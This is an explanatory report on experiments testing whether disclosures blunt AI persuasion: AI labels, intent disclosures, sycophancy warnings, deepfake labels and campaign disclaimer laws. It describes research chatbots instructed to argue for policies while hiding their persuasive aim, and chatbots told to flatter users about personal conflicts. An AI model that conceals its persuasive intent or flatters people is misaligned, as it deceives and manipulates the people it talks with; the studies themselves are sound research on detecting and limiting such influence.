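Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers described the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They gave the chatbot the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, including an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They also picked 60 policies on which the earlier chatbots had been relatively persuasive, so that there would be an effect for disclosure to weaken.

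The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups:

- 509 people saw an ordinary chat window with no disclosure.
- 494 people first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which explained that they were about to talk to a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the conversation.
- 497 people saw the same card with more information on it. They learned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for and that it had orders to hide its goal. The card also quoted the instructions, and the banner repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

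The chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure, because the server that ran it had no record of which version a participant had seen.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, but the intent disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's effect. The estimated gap between the AI label and the intent disclosure was 6.8 points (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 9.3) after adjusting for people's starting opinions. The estimated effect of the intent disclosure was in the same direction on all 60 policies, but the statistical model makes such agreement more likely by pulling the separate estimates towards their average.

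People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. About 15 per cent of them used a phrase of open disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with about 7 per cent in each of the other groups. The AI label did not raise persuasion knowledge, meaning people's awareness that someone was trying to persuade them. Persuasion knowledge was 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale in the intent-disclosure group than in the AI-label group.

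If manipulation is influence that would fail once the listener learned its purpose, the experiment offers a rough measure of it. About half of the chatbot's effect disappeared when people knew the purpose. But the card also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide that purpose, which may have put people more on guard than a plain statement of intent would have. The researchers tested all this information together, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Disclosure might reduce the effect less for a campaign that never told its chatbot to hide anything.

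### What "no effect" means here

Finding no significant difference between two groups does not show that they are the same. If Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had studied only 40 people in each group, their 90 per cent interval for the AI label's effect would have run from about −7 to 7 points, so the label could still have halved the chatbot's effect.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, because researchers have to rule out every effect beyond a limit they chose in advance, usually the smallest effect they would care about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set the limit at 3.7 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. If d is the label's true effect on persuasion, they had to reject two hypotheses:

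d ≤ −3.7 and d ≥ 3.7.

The researchers estimated d at 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. This estimate is 3.1 standard errors above the lower limit of −3.7 points and 3.0 below the upper limit of 3.7. If the true effect were at either limit, chance would produce an estimate this far inside it less than twice in 1,000 experiments, so the researchers could reject both hypotheses. The 90 per cent interval leads to the same conclusion because it runs from −1.97 to 2.08, wholly inside the limits. Researchers use a 90 per cent interval here because each of the two tests allows a 5 per cent chance of error in one direction.

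The estimate of 0.06 is smaller than the half-point gap in the table because it adjusts for people's initial views. Those who saw the AI label started out slightly less favourable to their policies, so their support had a little more room to rise.

The test was set to rule out a reduction of 3.7 points, which is more than a quarter of the chatbot's effect, and a regulator might care about a smaller reduction. The data would still have passed with a limit as low as 2.1 points. The AI label might therefore reduce persuasion by up to about a sixth, but its effect can't have been close to that of the intent disclosure.

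### Why knowing that it is AI matters so little

The simplest explanation is that people already knew they were talking with an AI. When asked whom they had talked with, 98 per cent of participants who had seen no disclosure said an AI chatbot, as did 99 per cent in the other two groups. The label was noticeable, since 97.8 per cent of those who saw it remembered it afterwards, though almost 30 per cent of those who had seen no label also remembered one.

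AI labels may not make a message less persuasive, even when they tell people something new. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Only 31 per cent of the people who were told nothing thought AI was the author, compared with 94.6 per cent of those who saw the AI label.

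In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by 0.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 2.0. The researchers did not run an equivalence test, but that interval is narrow enough to exclude a large reduction in persuasion. The comparison between the AI label and the human label is less conclusive, because the AI label might have reduced persuasion by up to 2.9 points. The researchers had also corrected the messages' factual errors and called the model an "expert", so a plainer label on a less careful message might reduce persuasion more.

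*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people talked with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. It was presented to some as AI and to others as a human, under the label "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two labels. In their comments, 45 per cent of the people who had talked with the "expert" clearly took it for a human, and 21 per cent suspected AI.

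On this evidence, passing for human makes an invented supporter little more persuasive once a conversation has started. It may still make people more likely to reply in the first place, which the experiment did not test.

However, the 554 participants in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) gave up more of their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories when they thought they were talking with a human, according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, which reviews the study. Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI might therefore weaken persuasion somewhat when people would otherwise think it was human.

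Earlier studies of AI labels also disagree, partly because they measured different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label to be less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. Gallegos and colleagues measured whether arguments changed people's minds, which such judgments predict poorly.

### Warnings about a chatbot's behaviour

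Telling people how a chatbot behaves does not always protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also said that such flattery harms relationships and well-being.

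Identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their perception of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not significantly change whether people thought they had been in the right or planned to make amends.

The contrast between opinions and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. With the flattery warnings, people's belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as perceived objectivity, which fell by 0.11. The intervals for the drop in belief extend to 0.2, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. They did not find an effect on this belief, but they also did not show that any effect was negligible.

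The warnings may have had less effect than the British intent disclosure because they were vaguer. People read what the chatbot "may" do and had to work out whether it was actually doing so, while the British participants learned exactly what the chatbot would argue and how. People may also be more willing to question a stranger's case for a policy than a compliment about their own behaviour.

### Labelled images and deepfakes

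Labels have more effect on pictures than on arguments, because a reader can judge an argument by its content, whoever wrote it, but a picture is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label calling the image manipulated reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, so a labelled fake might spread about as far as an unlabelled one.

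Some people still believe a video after learning it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched what looked like a secret recording of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. In the second of three experiments, the researchers varied the warning people saw beforehand.

| What people saw | Average rating of guilt, from −3 to 3 | Thought him guilty because of the video |
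|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, with a reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, with a warning that this video is one | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real video with the confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The specific warning removed about 63 per cent of the deepfake's effect on ratings of guilt, calculated as (2.14 − 0.62)/(2.14 + 0.29). Much of the remaining effect came from people who accepted the warning. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty. People in that experiment who saw the deepfake with a warning also thought the official less suitable for public office than people who had not heard the confession.

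These figures may exaggerate the problem. Participants knew nothing else about the official, while voters who already know a politician have other information to weigh against a fake. Some participants may also have accepted the confession only as part of a story. The groups in the second experiment were small, with 34 to 48 people each.

Warnings can also discredit genuine evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled a real video of the confession as a deepfake, the share of people who judged the official guilty based on the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. A guilty politician would benefit if a platform made that mistake. Even the general reminder lowered the guilt rating for the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49, without making people significantly more likely to call it fake.

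General warnings do little to help people identify deepfakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, viewers were told that at least one of the five videos they were watching was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent picked out the fake and no other video, and nearly half labelled more than one video as fake.

### Whether people can tell who is speaking

A disclosure can't help people identify the speaker if they don't notice it. Scott Brennen's team at New York University showed people advertisements for invented candidates in county races, with Michigan's required label, Florida's, or none. Many viewers did not notice the labels, Brennen says in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested a mock mayoral advertisement and found that many viewers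 also missed disclosures in small type, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

People can also misread a label they have seen. Michigan's wording describes a video as "manipulated by technical means" and does not mention AI. Brennen found that people who saw it generally assumed someone had used ordinary video editing. Florida's label mentions generative AI but does not indicate whether the events in the video happened.

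Identity disclosures seem most useful for written messages, since most people in the study by Gallegos and colleagues could not tell that AI had written them. Disclosures added almost nothing for the British participants, whose chatbot gave long, polished answers full of facts. Text messages probably fall somewhere in between. Reporters who studied the messages from "John with Friends for Peace" could not tell at first whether a machine had written them, so we can't assume that 98 per cent of voters would recognise a texting agent.

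Even a label that voters read and understand identifies only a technology, not the principal.

### Whether the principal pays a price

The intent disclosure made people judge the campaign more harshly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked the same four questions about the organisation as in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, including the one on public accountability. Compared with the AI label, the intent disclosure raised support for penalising the campaign by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. It also reduced how acceptable people found the campaign's methods by about the same amount. The AI label alone had no such effect, presumably because everyone already knew about the AI.

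The extra penalty was modest, with the average rising from about 3.5 to 3.8. That is still below the neutral point of 4, so people on the whole leaned slightly against condemning the campaign even after reading its instructions. Americans who had only imagined a chatbot in the earlier experiment were harsher, averaging about 4.7. A real conversation may be less objectionable than an imagined one, but the imagined campaign also opposed participants on an issue they cared about. Neither experiment let people act on their judgement, for example by voting against a candidate.

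Labels on political advertisements also lower people's opinion of the candidate responsible. In the New York experiment, the effect was small and came from people rating candidates of their own party or of no stated party. Brennen thinks people already rated the other party's candidates so low that the label could hardly lower those ratings further. He considers the lower ratings from a candidate's own side important because advertisements do more to raise money and turnout than to change minds.

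When the advertisement attacked an opponent, the label slightly lowered the attacker's ratings but did not improve the opponent's. The researchers measured appeal and trustworthiness, so the effect on either candidate's votes is unknown.

This penalty depends little on how badly a campaign behaves. The consultants' foundation made two versions of its mayoral advertisement, one with the candidate's voice and facial expressions generated by AI and one with no AI content. Approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, and viewers became more distrustful even if the advertisement contained no AI. The foundation's industry would prefer fewer disclaimers, but Brennen's results also suggest that labels hurt the candidates who carry them. If a harmless voice-over and a fabricated confession carry the same label, voters can't use it to punish the worse conduct.

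Suggesting that a chatbot is biased can also reduce support for politicians who have done nothing wrong. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger messages implying that ChatGPT was biased lowered trust in AI chatbots generally by 0.10 standard deviations and support for politicians who use AI to gather information on policy by 0.24.

### Objections to intent disclosure

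People may stop paying attention to a notice they see often. The British participants saw theirs once, on a card they had to keep open for at least ten seconds, and 79 per cent remembered it correctly at the end of the survey. The notice reduced persuasion by an estimated 8.6 points among people who took it in because they were shown it. If familiarity cut the share who take it in to 40 per cent and nothing else changed, the average reduction would be about 3.4 points (0.4 × 8.6). Nobody has yet measured how quickly attention fades, which would require showing the same people the notice over several weeks.

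A campaign could also describe its intent misleadingly. The researchers' card accurately quoted the chatbot's real instructions, but a campaign writing its own notice would have an incentive to use milder words. Defend Our Courts said its aim was to inform voters, which was not obviously false but left out the aim of electing Chris Taylor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

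Auditing the instructions alone might not be enough. A campaign could combine instructions that mention only answering questions politely with software that, like Hackenburg and colleagues', picks the most persuasive reply. An auditor would also need to examine how the system was trained and how it selects its replies.

The most serious practical problem is that disclosure would put honest campaigns at a disadvantage to dishonest ones. On the British figures, a campaign that disclosed its intent would need about twice as many conversations to shift opinion by the same total amount, and people would think worse of it afterwards. It might also get fewer conversations, because a voter who read the notice on her phone could delete the text, whereas participants had to complete two rounds before they could continue with the survey.

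Campaigns seem to disclose AI use very rarely. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected material from 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. They reviewed 505 posts on X with images that a detector had classified as AI-generated and found no disclosures. They found one disclosure on the campaign websites. Overall, candidates in states with laws on AI election content did not use measurably less of it, though federal candidates in those states used slightly less.

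Many of the posts probably didn't legally need a label, because most of the state laws cover only deceptive content. Some may also have been wrongly flagged. When the researchers tested the detector on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the others. It flagged only 6.1 per cent of the campaigns' images, so a good number of the 505 could be false alarms. But unless nearly all of them were, candidates who use AI images on X rarely say so.

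Most political consultants say they disapprove of hiding AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a survey in which only 20 per cent of Republican consultants and 11 per cent of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make an advertisement entirely with AI and not disclose it. Disapproval alone may not be enough to make campaigns disclose in a close race. A campaign has a financial reason to comply only if the expected penalty exceeds what it would gain by staying silent. Intent disclosure works, which increases the gain from staying silent. A campaign loses much less by making an identity disclosure in a conversation where people have already recognised the AI, but the disclosure achieves little for the same reason.

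A disclosure duty that applied only to AI would also treat similar conduct differently, since a campaign could avoid the notice by having volunteers paste in replies a chatbot wrote. Legislators would have to decide whether to require disclosure whenever AI writes a message, or only when AI also sends it.

Sponsor disclosure, the notice most directly connected to accountability, has not been tested for AI personas. The British participants all learned that a campaign was behind the chatbot, but not the campaign's name. Naming the sponsor might make a chatbot less persuasive to people who dislike that sponsor and more persuasive to people who trust it. The name might also mean nothing to anyone, as "Friends for Peace" did.

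Researchers could test whether disclosure works by having the same persona name no sponsor, give a committee's chosen name, or name whoever provided the money. A few days later, they could ask participants to identify who had contacted them and say whom they would blame for a false answer. The delay matters because voters may have to remember the sponsor until election day.
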